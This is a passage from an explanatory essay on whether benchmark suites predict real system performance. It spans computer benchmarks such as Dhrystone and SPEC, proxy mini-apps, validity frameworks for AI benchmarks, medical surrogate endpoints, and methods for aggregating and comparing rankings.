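# Whether Proxy Benchmark Suites Predict End-to-End System Performance

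## What is a proxy benchmark suite, and what is it used to decide?

A benchmark is a fixed task, or set of tasks, with a rule for scoring how well a computer, a program or an AI model does on it. A benchmark suite is a group of benchmarks that people run and report together, mostly to compare candidates. The suite is a proxy when the person reading the scores cares about some other outcome, called the target, such as how fast a firm's own software will run on a new server. Computer buyers were already relying on proxies in the 1960s, and people now rely on them to choose between AI models. In both cases, the quality of the choice depends on how well the scores predict the target.

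### An example: choosing a model for customer support

Suppose a company wants to automate its replies to customers who write in with a problem. It plans to use a pipeline, a system of several interacting parts. A retriever finds help articles relevant to the customer's message. A language model uses them to draft an answer, with tools for looking up an order or issuing a refund, and a checker blocks any draft that breaks company policy. The company cares about end-to-end performance, meaning how well the whole pipeline does its job, measured at its final output. It chooses a single target metric, the share of customers whose problem the pipeline resolves without help from a human agent.

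A company is choosing among three language models. Building and testing a pipeline for each would take months, so the company looks up the models' scores on public benchmarks of question answering and tool use, then ranks the models by their average score. It buys the top-ranked model before anyone has tried any of the three with its customers.

Everything around the compared system that can vary is usually called its environment, and much of it changes between the public tests and the help desk. The environment includes the tasks, data, users, tools, hardware, the grader that marks the answers, and the harness, which is the software that feeds tasks to a model, gives it tools and records its answers. Test questions tend to be clear and complete, while customers forget details such as their order numbers. The company's engineers will also write a different harness from the one the benchmark's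 developers wrote. The ranking stays the same if such changes help or hurt all three models equally, but it may change if they help one model more than another.

### Why not test the real thing?

The company could often send a share of its customers to each pipeline and compare the results. But this would take time and money, since every new model on the market would need another trial, and a bad candidate would issue wrong refunds to real people during the trial.

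Running full programs is especially slow for processor designers. To see which parts of a program a chip spends its time on, they run it under software that records every jump in the code. In *Control-Flow Profiling for Workload Representativeness*, Madhav (2026) found that this typically made programs run about 45 times slower, so a shorter input that exercises the same code saves a lot of time. Designers also need shorter inputs when they simulate a chip that does not exist yet, because simulation is slow and they have no real chip to test instead.

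The remaining reason to use a proxy is secrecy. A laboratory that simulates weapons cannot give its programs to every chip maker that wants its business. *Preparing for the Future* (Matsuoka, Domke and colleagues, 2022), a position paper on supercomputer design, notes that laboratories use stand-in programs to communicate with vendors when the full ones are "too complex or classified". The support company has a milder form of this problem if it would rather not send its customers' messages to three outside suppliers.

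### From synthetic programs to proxy applications

Benchmarks began as a way to choose which computers to buy. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice to 1962, when the Auerbach Corporation developed reports on how different machines handled specific prototype tasks, so that buyers did not have to weigh every feature on a vendor's list. By 1976 the US government had standard libraries of mock programs to help it decide what to buy.

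Dhrystone, which Reinhold Weicker published in 1984, is a synthetic benchmark, a program that does no useful work but is meant to represent real software by matching its statistics. According to the abstract of *Dhrystone*, Weicker used data on how programmers write operating systems and similar software to build a loop of 100 statements with the same mix of statement types and data types. The score was the number of times the loop ran per second.

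Dhrystone only loosely resembled typical programs, and writers of compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, exploited the differences. *Synthetic Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, reports that an optimizing compiler could discard 25% of Dhrystone's code. One compiler had a shortcut for the way Dhrystone copies strings of text, which raised the overall score by 20% to 30%, but more than 99% of the string copies in typical programs could not have used it. In *Dhrystone Benchmark*, Weicker (1988) issued a second version to block some of these tricks, but still advised users to run more than one benchmark.

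Workstation makers went further and gave up on synthetic programs. In October 1988 Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS and Sun founded the body now called the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, or SPEC. Its first suite, released a year later, had ten programs, most of them real applications or close to it, including a C compiler, a circuit simulator and a quantum chemistry program. SPEC supplies the source code, which its members have already adapted to many kinds of machine, and the tester compiles it and tunes the system for the best result. According to Dixit's *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks*, the tester times each program, compares the time with that of a reference machine, a DEC VAX 780, and averages the ten ratios into one figure. Within a few years, special software could speed up two of the ten programs enough to inflate the average. SPEC replaced the suite in 1992 with twenty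 programs in two groups, and its members voted against combining the groups into a single number.

SPEC's suite used real programs as proxies for users' own, which Dixit acknowledged was a compromise. The best benchmark for any user is the user's own program, but users have thousands of programs between them, many are proprietary, and a suite containing a fair share of them would take too long to adapt and run.

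Benchmark suites can also be the target that a proxy stands in for. SPEC programs come with a short "train" input and a full one, and chip and compiler engineers often use the short run in place of the long run. Madhav compared the two across dozens of programs. Some pairs matched closely, but in a program for designing logic circuits, the short run never reached the parts of the code that accounted for 51.2% of the instructions in the full run. An engineer who tuned a chip on that short run would miss this code, even if the full benchmark resembled a customer's software.

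Supercomputing programs run to hundreds of thousands or millions of lines, and a laboratory may need to know years ahead how they will perform on a machine that is still being designed. In the 2000s, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States began writing what *Improving performance via mini-applications* calls "small self-contained proxies for real applications". A typical mini-app, or proxy application, is a few thousand lines long. It leaves out most of the science and keeps one feature that governs the full program's speed, such as the way processors exchange data at the edges of a grid. The US Exascale Computing Project prepared software for the country's largest machines, and its *Proxy App Quality Standards and Best Practices* requires each proxy app to produce a figure of merit, which should represent the full program's performance.

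Japanese engineers used proxy applications to design the Fugaku supercomputer, and had to shrink them further to run them in a processor simulator. Matsuoka and colleagues doubt that such a deep design effort could have succeeded without proxies, but they also collected complaints about them. In one anecdote, a laboratory intended its proxy to represent calculations on an irregular mesh. The proxy created that mesh by converting a regular one, so the vendor used the regular mesh instead and gained speed that the real application could not have gained.

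Engineers still rank chips this way. *NVIDIA Vera* (2026) compares Nvidia's new Vera processor with three others on four mini-apps, and Vera was fastest on three of them. The comparison also shows how the software environment can affect a result, since Intel's Granite Rapids did badly on a molecular docking program because a compiler setting left much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. *On Similarity of Computational Kernels in our Codes and Proxies* (McKinsey, Brink and Pearce, 2026), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports that it is often unknown how well benchmarks represent the simulation codes people care about, and that existing ways of checking take a lot of manual work.

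### How machine learning came to rely on suites

Machine learning got its benchmarks from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had become sceptical after years of funding projects that made grand promises about translation and vision. In the late 1980s it adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, in which all competitors received the same training data and a referee scored their programs on test data the competitors had not seen. According to Raji and colleagues, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation who had been getting results twice a year could now check an idea every hour.

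The habit of testing on shared datasets spread through a public repository that the University of California at Irvine opened in 1987. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) points out that splitting data into a training part and a test part was old practice by then. Reusing the same split datasets as benchmarks changed the field, because researchers could then rank learning algorithms by how well the resulting models did on the test part. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists the parts of this type of benchmark: a learning problem, a standard dataset divided in two, a metric (the rule that turns a model's answers into a score), and a public leaderboard.

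People use these rankings to make two kinds of decision, which are easy to confuse. The support company is choosing which finished model to use, while others are deciding how to make the next model. A research group may want to know, for instance, which optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training) to use. The group discards the models it trains for the test and hopes that the method that did best on small problems will do best on a large one. Freiesleben and Zezulka observe that new methods now win acceptance largely by beating the best earlier score on some benchmark.

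As their ambitions grew, researchers moved from single datasets to suites. *PMLB* (Olson, La Cava and colleagues, 2017) collects many real and simulated datasets so that researchers can see where each learning method is strong or weak. For language, GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE combined several tasks as a test of general language understanding. Raji and colleagues object to treating a set of tasks as a test of something so general. DARPA's contests covered narrow jobs such as transcribing speech, so anyone could compare the test with the job, but "language understanding" does not name a definite job to compare a test with. Under the right sampling conditions, a test score estimates how the model would do on fresh items from the same source, but inferring its performance on another task requires further assumptions, which researchers discuss under the heading of validity.

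### Level, order and winner

The support company could want any of three things from the public scores, and a proxy can supply one without the others.

A team might want to predict the level of performance, meaning how many problems the pipeline will resolve. It might want the order of the candidates, so that it knows which model to use if its favourite becomes too expensive, or it might only want the winner. Let *p* be a model's proxy score and *t* its result on the target. The proxy predicts the level if *p* is close to *t* for each model. It predicts the order if, for every pair of models, the one with the higher *p* also has the higher *t*. It predicts the winner if the model with the highest *p* also has the highest *t*.

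Suppose the company did build all three pipelines after all, with these (invented) results:

| Model | Average public score (%) | Problems resolved by the pipeline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 91 | 64 |
| B | 84 | 58 |
| C | 70 | 41 |

The public scores rank the models correctly, so the company can use them to choose which one to buy, but they don't predict the share of cases a model will resolve. If 10,000 customers write in each month and the company reads 91% as a resolution rate, it will keep enough staff for 900 unresolved cases and face 3,600.

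If model C had resolved 60% of problems instead of 41%, the proxy would have wrongly ranked B above C, but the company would still have bought the best model. Small errors in level can harm the choice more than these large ones. If two models score 62 and 63 on a proxy and then resolve 64% and 62% of problems, the proxy is off by at most two points but favors the worse model. Choosing that model lowers the resolution rate by only two points, so it is useful to ask how much worse the chosen model is as well as how often the choice is wrong. Full agreement on order is a demanding standard, and with many candidates people usually settle for a rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree.

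Hardware buyers often want the ratio of two machines' speeds, which gives more information than their order but less than their absolute levels. A buyer needs this ratio to decide whether a faster machine justifies its price. *Synthetic Benchmarks* includes an exercise in which students run Dhrystone and a substantial real program, such as a C compiler, on two computers and check whether the ratio is the same for both programs.

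*Assessing the role of mini-applications in predicting key performance characteristics* (Barrett, Crozier and colleagues, 2015) reports this sort of test on Sandia's mini-apps. Most of its comparisons are relative, because a program of a few thousand lines will not take the same number of seconds as its parent. One comparison paired miniFE with Charon, a semiconductor device simulator. The team raised the memory speed of two machines by 66% and timed the part of each program that solves large systems of equations. On one machine, that part ran 19% faster in both programs. On the other, it ran 23% faster in Charon and 28% faster in miniFE. Someone deciding whether to pay for faster memory could have used miniFE to predict the direction of the change on both machines and, roughly, its size.

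On runs across thousands of processor cores, whether miniFE predicted Charon's behaviour depended on how Charon was set up. When Charon used multigrid, a technique for speeding up its equation solver, the researchers judged that miniFE did not predict Charon's behaviour, because miniFE contains no computation of that type. When Charon used a simpler technique, they wrote that the agreement was too loose for some hardware designers but might be good enough for a programmer trying out new ways to write the code.

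## What makes a set of tasks a valid stand-in for a deployed system?

Sandia's engineers could use miniFE to predict whether faster memory would speed up Charon's equation solving, but not to predict how Charon would behave with multigrid on thousands of cores. It therefore makes little sense to call miniFE valid or invalid without saying what for. The claim that needs justifying is that the proxy gives the same answer as the target would for particular systems, in particular environments and for a particular decision.

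The support company might claim that, of models A, B and C, the one with the highest average public score will resolve the most problems when working with the company's help articles and refund tool for customers who write in English. This claim covers only three models, so evidence for it does not extend to a model that comes out next year. The claim is also only about which model will resolve the most problems, not how many, so the company would need more evidence before using the scores to plan its staffing.

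### Four kinds of validity

Psychologists have long worried about whether their tests are valid, because they test for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Several of their terms are now common in writing about benchmarks. A suite has *content validity* if its tasks cover all the important parts of the job, and *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning. It has *predictive validity* if its scores predict a later or outside result, and *external validity* if its findings hold for tasks, users and machines other than those in the test.

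A suite can have one kind of validity and lack another. Dhrystone's realistic mix of statements gave it some content validity, but compiler writers' shortcuts damaged its predictive validity. MiniFE lacks some content validity because it leaves out Charon's semiconductor physics, yet it predicted the benefit of faster memory fairly well.

AIME, a school mathematics exam that forbids calculators, may well measure skill at exam mathematics, which would give it construct validity. But *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) points out that the exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score is therefore weak evidence about problems with large numbers, which limits AIME's external validity.

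ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, has the opposite strengths. Models that rank high on it tend to rank high on other image collections too, but its scoring rule is a doubtful measure of image classification. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that a model got full credit if any of its five guesses matched the label. For a photo labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model could guess the right breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan, and still get full credit.

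A company that only wants to pick a model would not need construct validity if it had good evidence of predictive validity. It rarely has that evidence in advance, because getting it requires results from the deployed system, which the company hoped to avoid collecting. The other kinds of validity give it indirect reasons to trust the scores.

### From a score to a decision

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. They write the argument as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models F, A is the assumptions that lead from the scores to the conclusion, and I is the conclusion. They set out conditions for five types of inference, and more of these conditions must hold the further a conclusion goes beyond the test.

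A score of 84% means only that model B answered 84% of these particular items correctly. Freiesleben and Zezulka call it *generalization* to conclude that B would do about as well on fresh items from the same source. To draw that conclusion, the company must assume that the model and the test items are independent, that the items are random draws from one source, and that there are enough of them. With 100 items, chance alone could easily put such a model's score anywhere from about 77% to 91%.

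The number of test items a benchmark needs depends on the conclusion it is meant to support. A 2017 contest drew 160 submissions that predicted how 15-year-olds were faring, using a survey of more than 4,200 American families. When researchers repeatedly redrew the test data at random, the top-ranked model for predicting school grades changed more than half the time. The contest could not reliably identify a winner, but it gave good evidence that all the models predicted poorly.

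*Extrapolation* uses results on one benchmark to draw conclusions about others. The company might want to infer that a model that leads on one set of support questions would also lead on a set from another industry. This requires that results hold across related problems and data, and that a score on one metric helps predict scores on other relevant metrics. The evidence comes mostly from running the models on the other sets.

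*Conceptualization* is the inference from a group of benchmarks to the task people have in mind, such as customer support. For this inference to hold, the test problem has to describe that task, the data have to represent its variety, and the metric has to reflect what counts as success. Running more tests is not enough to establish this, so someone has to compare the test items with the job. For example, if every test question includes an order number, the suite leaves out customers who forget theirs.

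A *decision* inference goes from "model A is the best at customer support" to "we should buy model A". The decision rule has to reflect costs and benefits, so a company that loses more from a wrong refund than from an unanswered question needs to give wrong refunds more weight. The rule must also be fair to different groups of customers and avoid harmful wider effects. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of standardized testing that changes what schools teach.

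The remaining inference, *predictability*, uses the best score so far to infer the best score possible. The company would need this inference only if all three models did badly and it had to decide whether to wait for a better one. It would then have to rule out other explanations for the low scores, such as too narrow a range of models or information missing from the data.

To apply the framework, a user states the intended conclusion, lists its conditions, gathers evidence for and against them, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka give up most claims about levels of performance and keep claims about how models rank. Their conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so a modest claim may still hold when one of them fails. The framework sets no threshold for sufficient evidence, so a buyer has to judge how much is enough from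 the consequences of a mistake.

### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues examined how much of this evidence benchmark developers provide. Their 29 expert reviewers read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, a reader has little basis for telling whether the leading model's margin was due to chance.

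Of the papers, 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Although 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, nearly half of those definitions covered disputed concepts such as harmlessness.

These figures cover only what papers report, and a benchmark may predict well even if its makers never checked. The reviewers also disagreed on some judgements. On the 46 papers that two people reviewed, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. This inconsistency matters more for questions such as whether a definition is contested than for whether a paper contains a statistical test, which is easier to see.

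Bean and colleagues also applied their recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They judged it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but asked for more clarity when people use it to test logical reasoning. They noted that models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions. The likely reason is contamination, which means that a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them. This breaks the first condition for generalization.

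### Similar behaviour and similar results

Engineers have two main ways to support a claim that a proxy will predict a target. They can show that the proxy resembles the target, for instance that it puts the same demands on a processor. They can also run both on several systems and compare the results.

Chip designers have gone furthest in making proxies resemble the original workloads. *Data Motif-based Proxy Benchmarks for Big Data and AI Workloads* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) describes proxies for five large jobs, including sorting 100 gigabytes of text and training two image-recognition networks. The original jobs took between 24 minutes and almost two hours on a five-machine cluster, and would have taken far longer in a chip simulator.

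The team recorded where each job spent its time and rebuilt it from eight types of basic operation, such as sorting, sampling and matrix arithmetic. The proxy for the sorting job started as 70% sorting, 20% graph operations and 10% sampling. A tuning program then adjusted settings such as the amount of data and the number of parallel tasks until each measure of the proxy's behaviour was within a set margin, such as 15%, of the original's. The measures included the mix of instructions, use of the chip's caches (small, fast memories) and traffic to main memory and disk.

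For each measure, the researchers calculated accuracy as 1 − |*p* − *r*| / *r*, where *r* is the real job's value and *p* the proxy's. Average accuracy ranged from 91% to 94% across the five jobs, and the proxies ran in 8 to 18 seconds. An industrial partner had already used an earlier version of the method to help design an ARM processor (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2017, *A Dwarf-based Scalable Big Data Benchmarking Methodology*).

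The tuning program targeted these same measures, so high accuracy on the original machines is unsurprising. Average accuracy stayed above 90% even when the team changed the number of machines and their memory, which is more impressive. One proxy also stayed accurate when its input changed from mostly zeros to no zeros, a change that nearly doubled the real job's memory traffic.

Even so, two programs that behave alike on one machine can behave differently on another. Suppose a job and its proxy both find 90% of the data they need in a chip's cache. A larger cache would hold the rest of the job's data, but it would not help the proxy, which reads its remaining data only once. A designer who relied on the proxy would wrongly conclude that a larger cache would not help the job.

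The choice of measures can also hide a difference between systems. Gao and Zhan's team ran the real jobs on several networked machines but each proxy on only one, so the proxies could not show the benefit of a faster network. An average error of 6% to 9% could hide a 5% difference between two chips, unless the error was similar on both.

The team compared results on two generations of Intel processor. The sorting job ran 1.6 times as fast on the newer one, and its proxy ran 1.61 times as fast. The other four proxies also showed speed-ups consistent with those of the real jobs. This is good evidence that the proxies can predict speed ratios, but comparing only two processors, one of them a newer generation, hardly tests whether the proxies can rank competing designs.

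Varghese, Akgun and colleagues (2014), in *Cloud Benchmarking for Performance*, tested a ranking of up to twelve types of machine that Amazon rents out. They measured each machine's memory, communication, arithmetic and storage with small benchmarks. They asked specialists how much each of these mattered to two applications, an insurance-risk simulation and a molecular simulation, and ranked the machines by weighted score. They then ran both applications and ranked the machines again by running time.

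| Application and mode | Correlation between the two rankings | Actual rank of the benchmarks' top choice |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance, one thread | about 0.93 | 2 |
| Insurance, 16 threads | just over 0.60 | 2 |
| Molecular, one thread | about 0.90 | 4 |
| Molecular, 32 threads | just over 0.71 | 1 |

The benchmarks predicted the order of the machines much better when the applications ran on a single thread than when the work was split across parallel threads. For the insurance simulation on 16 threads, the benchmarks had ranked the fastest machine fourth and the third-fastest machine eleventh. However, the reported speed-ups suggest that the benchmarks' top choice was only about 6% slower than the fastest machine in that test. The only test in which the benchmarks correctly picked the fastest machine was a parallel one, even though the correlation was weaker there.

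Varghese and colleagues advise users to change the weights if the two rankings differ significantly. This may improve the proxy, but users would then need to check the new weights on other machines or applications, because the results that prompted the change no longer provide an independent test.

### What medicine learned about proxies

Comparing results on existing systems does not account for people building new systems partly to improve the proxy. Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for an outcome patients care about, usually because they are available sooner. For example, tumour growth can stand in for survival.

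A well-known failure of a proxy concerns extra, premature heartbeats. Echt, Liebson and colleagues note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991) that these beats are a risk factor for death after a heart attack, and that doctors often treated them with drugs. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the extra beats would prevent deaths. It took patients whose extra beats a drug had already been shown to suppress, and randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo.

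NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The investigators had stopped this part of the trial early because of the excess deaths. Extra beats were associated with a higher risk of death, but the drugs that suppressed them more than doubled the death rate.

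The statistician Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. This requires the surrogate to "capture" any relationship between the treatment and the true endpoint. Once researchers know a patient's history on the surrogate, learning which treatment the patient received should not add to what they know about the patient's risk.

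Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, express this with a simple model. Let *Z* be 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true endpoint. The treatment changes *S* by α and *T* by β on average. Then

*T* = μ + β<sub>S</sub>*Z* + γ*S* + error, with β<sub>S</sub> = β − γα.

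Here μ is a constant, γ is the change in *T* associated with a one-unit increase in *S* among patients on the same treatment, and β<sub>S</sub> is the part of the treatment's effect on *T* that *S* does not account for. Prentice's criteria require that the treatment affects both *S* and *T*, that *S* is related to *T*, and that β<sub>S</sub> is zero.

The same equation applies to a benchmark if *Z* marks a change to a model. Suppose that, across existing models, each extra point on a public benchmark is associated with a 0.6-point increase in the share of customer problems resolved. A supplier then teaches its model the benchmark's answer format, which raises its score by five points and changes nothing else. The effect on the score, α, is 5 and the effect on problems resolved, β, is 0, so β<sub>S</sub> is 0 − 0.6 × 5 = −3. The share of problems the model resolves will be three points lower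 than the company would expect from its score.

Prentice's criteria are hard to use in practice. The last one requires an effect of zero, and failing to detect an effect does not prove there is none. Molenberghs and colleagues found that the first three criteria failed in four of their five medical examples. They also calculated the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explained, (β − β<sub>S</sub>) / β, which should lie between 0 and 1. It was 1.34 in one study and −0.94 in another. A guideline for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, still calls the criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

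Molenberghs and colleagues recommend analyzing many trials together. Each trial gives one estimate of the treatment's effect on the surrogate and one of its effect on the true endpoint. If the surrogate is good, the effects on it predict the effects on the true endpoint from trial to trial. The trial-level *R*² measures how well they do so, and is 1 when the prediction is perfect. The researchers distinguish it from the individual-level *R*², which measures how closely the two endpoints are associated in individual patients after adjusting for treatment and trial.

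They applied this to progression-free survival, the time until a cancer patient's disease worsens or the patient dies, as a surrogate for overall survival. The trial-level *R*² was 0.94 in advanced ovarian cancer but only 0.57 in advanced colorectal cancer, so good evidence for a surrogate in one disease does not justify using it in another. Even in ovarian cancer the surrogate had little practical appeal, because the disease could take years to progress and death usually followed within months.

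These figures come from only four ovarian trials and two colorectal ones. To get enough data points, the researchers treated most of the hospitals as if each had run its own small trial. Every ovarian comparison was between the same two drug combinations, so the 0.94 is weak evidence about a drug that works differently.

*Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes a related measure, the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would justify expecting any improvement in the true endpoint. The support company could estimate something similar if it had changed its pipeline many times and recorded how each change affected both its test score and its resolution rate. It might find that it should ignore gains of less than four points on the test. But if all those changes were new prompts, the company would learn little about the effect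 of switching to another supplier's model.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes an extreme case, the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate helps patients on average, yet the treatment harms them. This can happen even in a randomized trial, because hidden factors may still influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Statisticians are still looking for ways to rule it out. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites several sets of conditions that do so, some of which researchers can check against data.

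A benchmark can track the target across existing systems and fail once someone improves the benchmark score directly. Stronger models may do better on both a public test and customer support because general ability helps with both, but training a model for the test may improve only its test score. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes many benchmark failures as a gap between proxy and target that selection or optimization exposes. It cautions that the gap alone does not identify its cause.

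Gains on a benchmark may carry over to the deployed system more often than gains on a surrogate endpoint carry over to patients' health, because a drug usually acts on a few processes in the body, while a better language model often improves at many tasks at once. Testing this requires measuring both the benchmark and the deployed system before and after a change.

### A checklist

A buyer or researcher can use these conditions to examine a proxy before relying on it.

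| Condition | What would show a violation |
|---|---|
| The claim names the systems, the environments and the decision. | Two readers of the same scores disagree about which models or users the claim covers. |
| The test items are new to the systems. | A model does clearly worse on fresh items of the same kind and difficulty. |
| The items represent the real work. | A common type of customer request is missing, or weighting the items by how often each type occurs changes the order. |
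| There are enough items for the decision. | Redrawing the items at random often changes the winner. |
| The score reflects the intended ability. | Many errors come from something else, such as the required answer format. |
| The metric reflects costs and benefits. | The winner changes when the company counts the cost of wrong refunds. |
| The result holds in the target's environment. | The order changes when engineers run the same models with the company's own tools and harness. |
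| The proxy has predicted the target before. | Past systems with higher proxy scores did no better on the target. |
| Improving the proxy improves the target. | A past change raised the proxy score but left the target the same or made it worse. |
| The new system resembles those in the evidence. | Its makers raised its score by a method that none of the earlier systems used. |

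## How is a ranking built, and how is agreement between two rankings measured?

To test whether a proxy ranks systems correctly, evaluators combine scores on many tasks into a single ranking, then compare it with the ranking on the target. Each step has several common formulas, and the choice of formula can change which system ranks first and how good the proxy appears.

### Averaging times and speeds

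Suppose computer X runs two programs in 10 and 40 seconds, while computer Y takes 20 seconds for each. Benchmark reports often divide each time by that of a reference machine. With X as the reference, Y's ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their arithmetic mean of 1.25 makes Y look 25% slower. With Y as the reference, X's ratios are 0.5 and 2, so X looks 25% slower. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. It is 1 in both cases, so the computers tie. The geometric mean, which Fleming and Wallace recommended for such ratios in 1986, gives the same comparison whichever machine is the reference.

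In *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, Smith (1988) objected that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". Computer X needs 50 seconds to finish both programs and computer Y needs 40, so Y gets more work done in a day if the buyer runs each program equally often. In an example Smith took from Fleming and Wallace's own article, the geometric mean ranked one of three processors as the fastest, although that processor took the longest to run the intended mix of programs.

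Smith advised adding up the times, weighted by each program's share of the buyer's work, and only then dividing by the reference machine's time. For speeds, such as operations per second, the equivalent is the harmonic mean, which equals total work divided by total time when every program does the same amount of work. The buyer must know their mix of programs to choose the weights, and no single set of weights suits every user of a published suite such as SPEC's.

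### From task scores to a leaderboard

Unlike times in seconds, accuracy scores don't add up to a meaningful total, but most leaderboards still average them to get a *mean score*. Others rank the models on each task and average the ranks (*mean rank*), or count how often a model beats another on a task (*win rate*). *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods for correcting models' stated confidence, uses win rates because they are easy to interpret as a method's estimated chance of beating a random rival in a new experiment.

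Mean rank and win rate always produce the same order. With *m* models, and a tie counting as half a win, *fev-bench* (2025) derives

win rate = 1 − (mean rank − 1) / (*m* − 1).

Ranking models by mean score can give a different order from ranking them by the number of tasks they win. Suppose model P scores 81, 71 and 40 on three tasks and model Q scores 80, 70 and 60. Q has the higher mean, 70 against 64, but P wins two of the three tasks. The mean is the better guide if a point is worth about the same on every task. If scores range over 70 points on one task and only five on another, the first task will largely decide the ranking by mean, and someone may prefer to count wins.

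When models are ranked by win rate, adding a new model can change the order of the old ones. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tasks in which two models tie for the lead. A new model loses to the first on six tasks and to the second on all nine, so the second moves ahead, although neither leader's task scores have changed.

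Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule for three or more candidates can meet certain reasonable demands for every possible set of votes, and Zhang and Hardt apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters. No rule that uses only the order of models on each task can always produce a coherent ranking, place one model above another when it does better on every task, prevent any single task from determining the result, and compare two models without regard to the others.

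Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for these problems in MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, treating accuracy, speed and answer length as voters. In 44 subjects, they found a case where adding one model reversed the order of two others. Majority voting avoids that problem but can produce cycles. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, which beat GPT-3.5, which beat GPT-4, and similar cycles appeared in 51 subjects. The researchers searched for these cases, so the counts show that such problems can occur in most subjects, not that a typical comparison is wrong. They also identified patterns in the rankings that rule out cycles. One of these patterns held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried.

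The choice of rule matters more when tasks disagree. Zhang and Hardt measured a suite's diversity from 0, when all tasks rank the models identically, to 1, when the rankings are unrelated. They then searched for the irrelevant change that most altered the overall ranking. In suites that use mean scores, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models' scores on that task but should leave their order unchanged. The worst such change reversed 11% of model pairs in GLUE, a language suite with a diversity of 0.16, and 54% in the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82. Narrowing the gaps on one task gives it less weight in the mean, and these weights determine the overall order when tasks disagree.

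When a suite's component scores agree more, its ranking can change much less with the rule used to combine them. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how models handle long texts, combines three category scores by harmonic mean. Switching to the arithmetic or geometric mean moved none of its 26 models by more than three places. A user can make the same check by recomputing a ranking under two or three rules. If the winner changes, the user needs a reason to prefer one rule, based on the job the system will do.

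The rule for combining task scores into a ranking also affects how easily a developer can cheat. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard a developer would have to train a model on to rank it first among 4,507 models. The median model would need training on 13 tasks if models were ranked by mean score and 22 if they were ranked by win rate.

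### Five models, scored twice

Once the company has a ranking, it can compare it with the ranking on the target. In this invented example, the company has five new candidates and has tried all of them with real customers.

| Model | Proxy score | Problems resolved (%) | Proxy rank | Target rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 54 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 80 | 61 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 71 | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 65 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
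| E | 50 | 35 | 5 | 5 |

Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be model *i*'s proxy score, *t<sub>i</sub>* its target score, *p̄* and *t̄* the averages, and *n* the number of models. *Pearson correlation* measures how close the points (*p<sub>i</sub>*, *t<sub>i</sub>*) lie to a straight line:

*r* = Σ(*p<sub>i</sub>* − *p̄*)(*t<sub>i</sub>* − *t̄*) / √[Σ(*p<sub>i</sub>* − *p̄*)² × Σ(*t<sub>i</sub>* − *t̄*)²].

Here *r* is 0.84. It would be the same if every proxy score were 20 points higher, so it doesn't measure how close the proxy scores are to the end-to-end scores. It can also be below 1 when the two rankings match exactly, if the points follow a curve. Benchmark scores often follow a curve because they flatten out near 100%.

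*Spearman's rho* avoids the second problem by using ranks. If *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks, and there are no ties,

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d<sub>i</sub>*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

The differences are −2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so *ρ* = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

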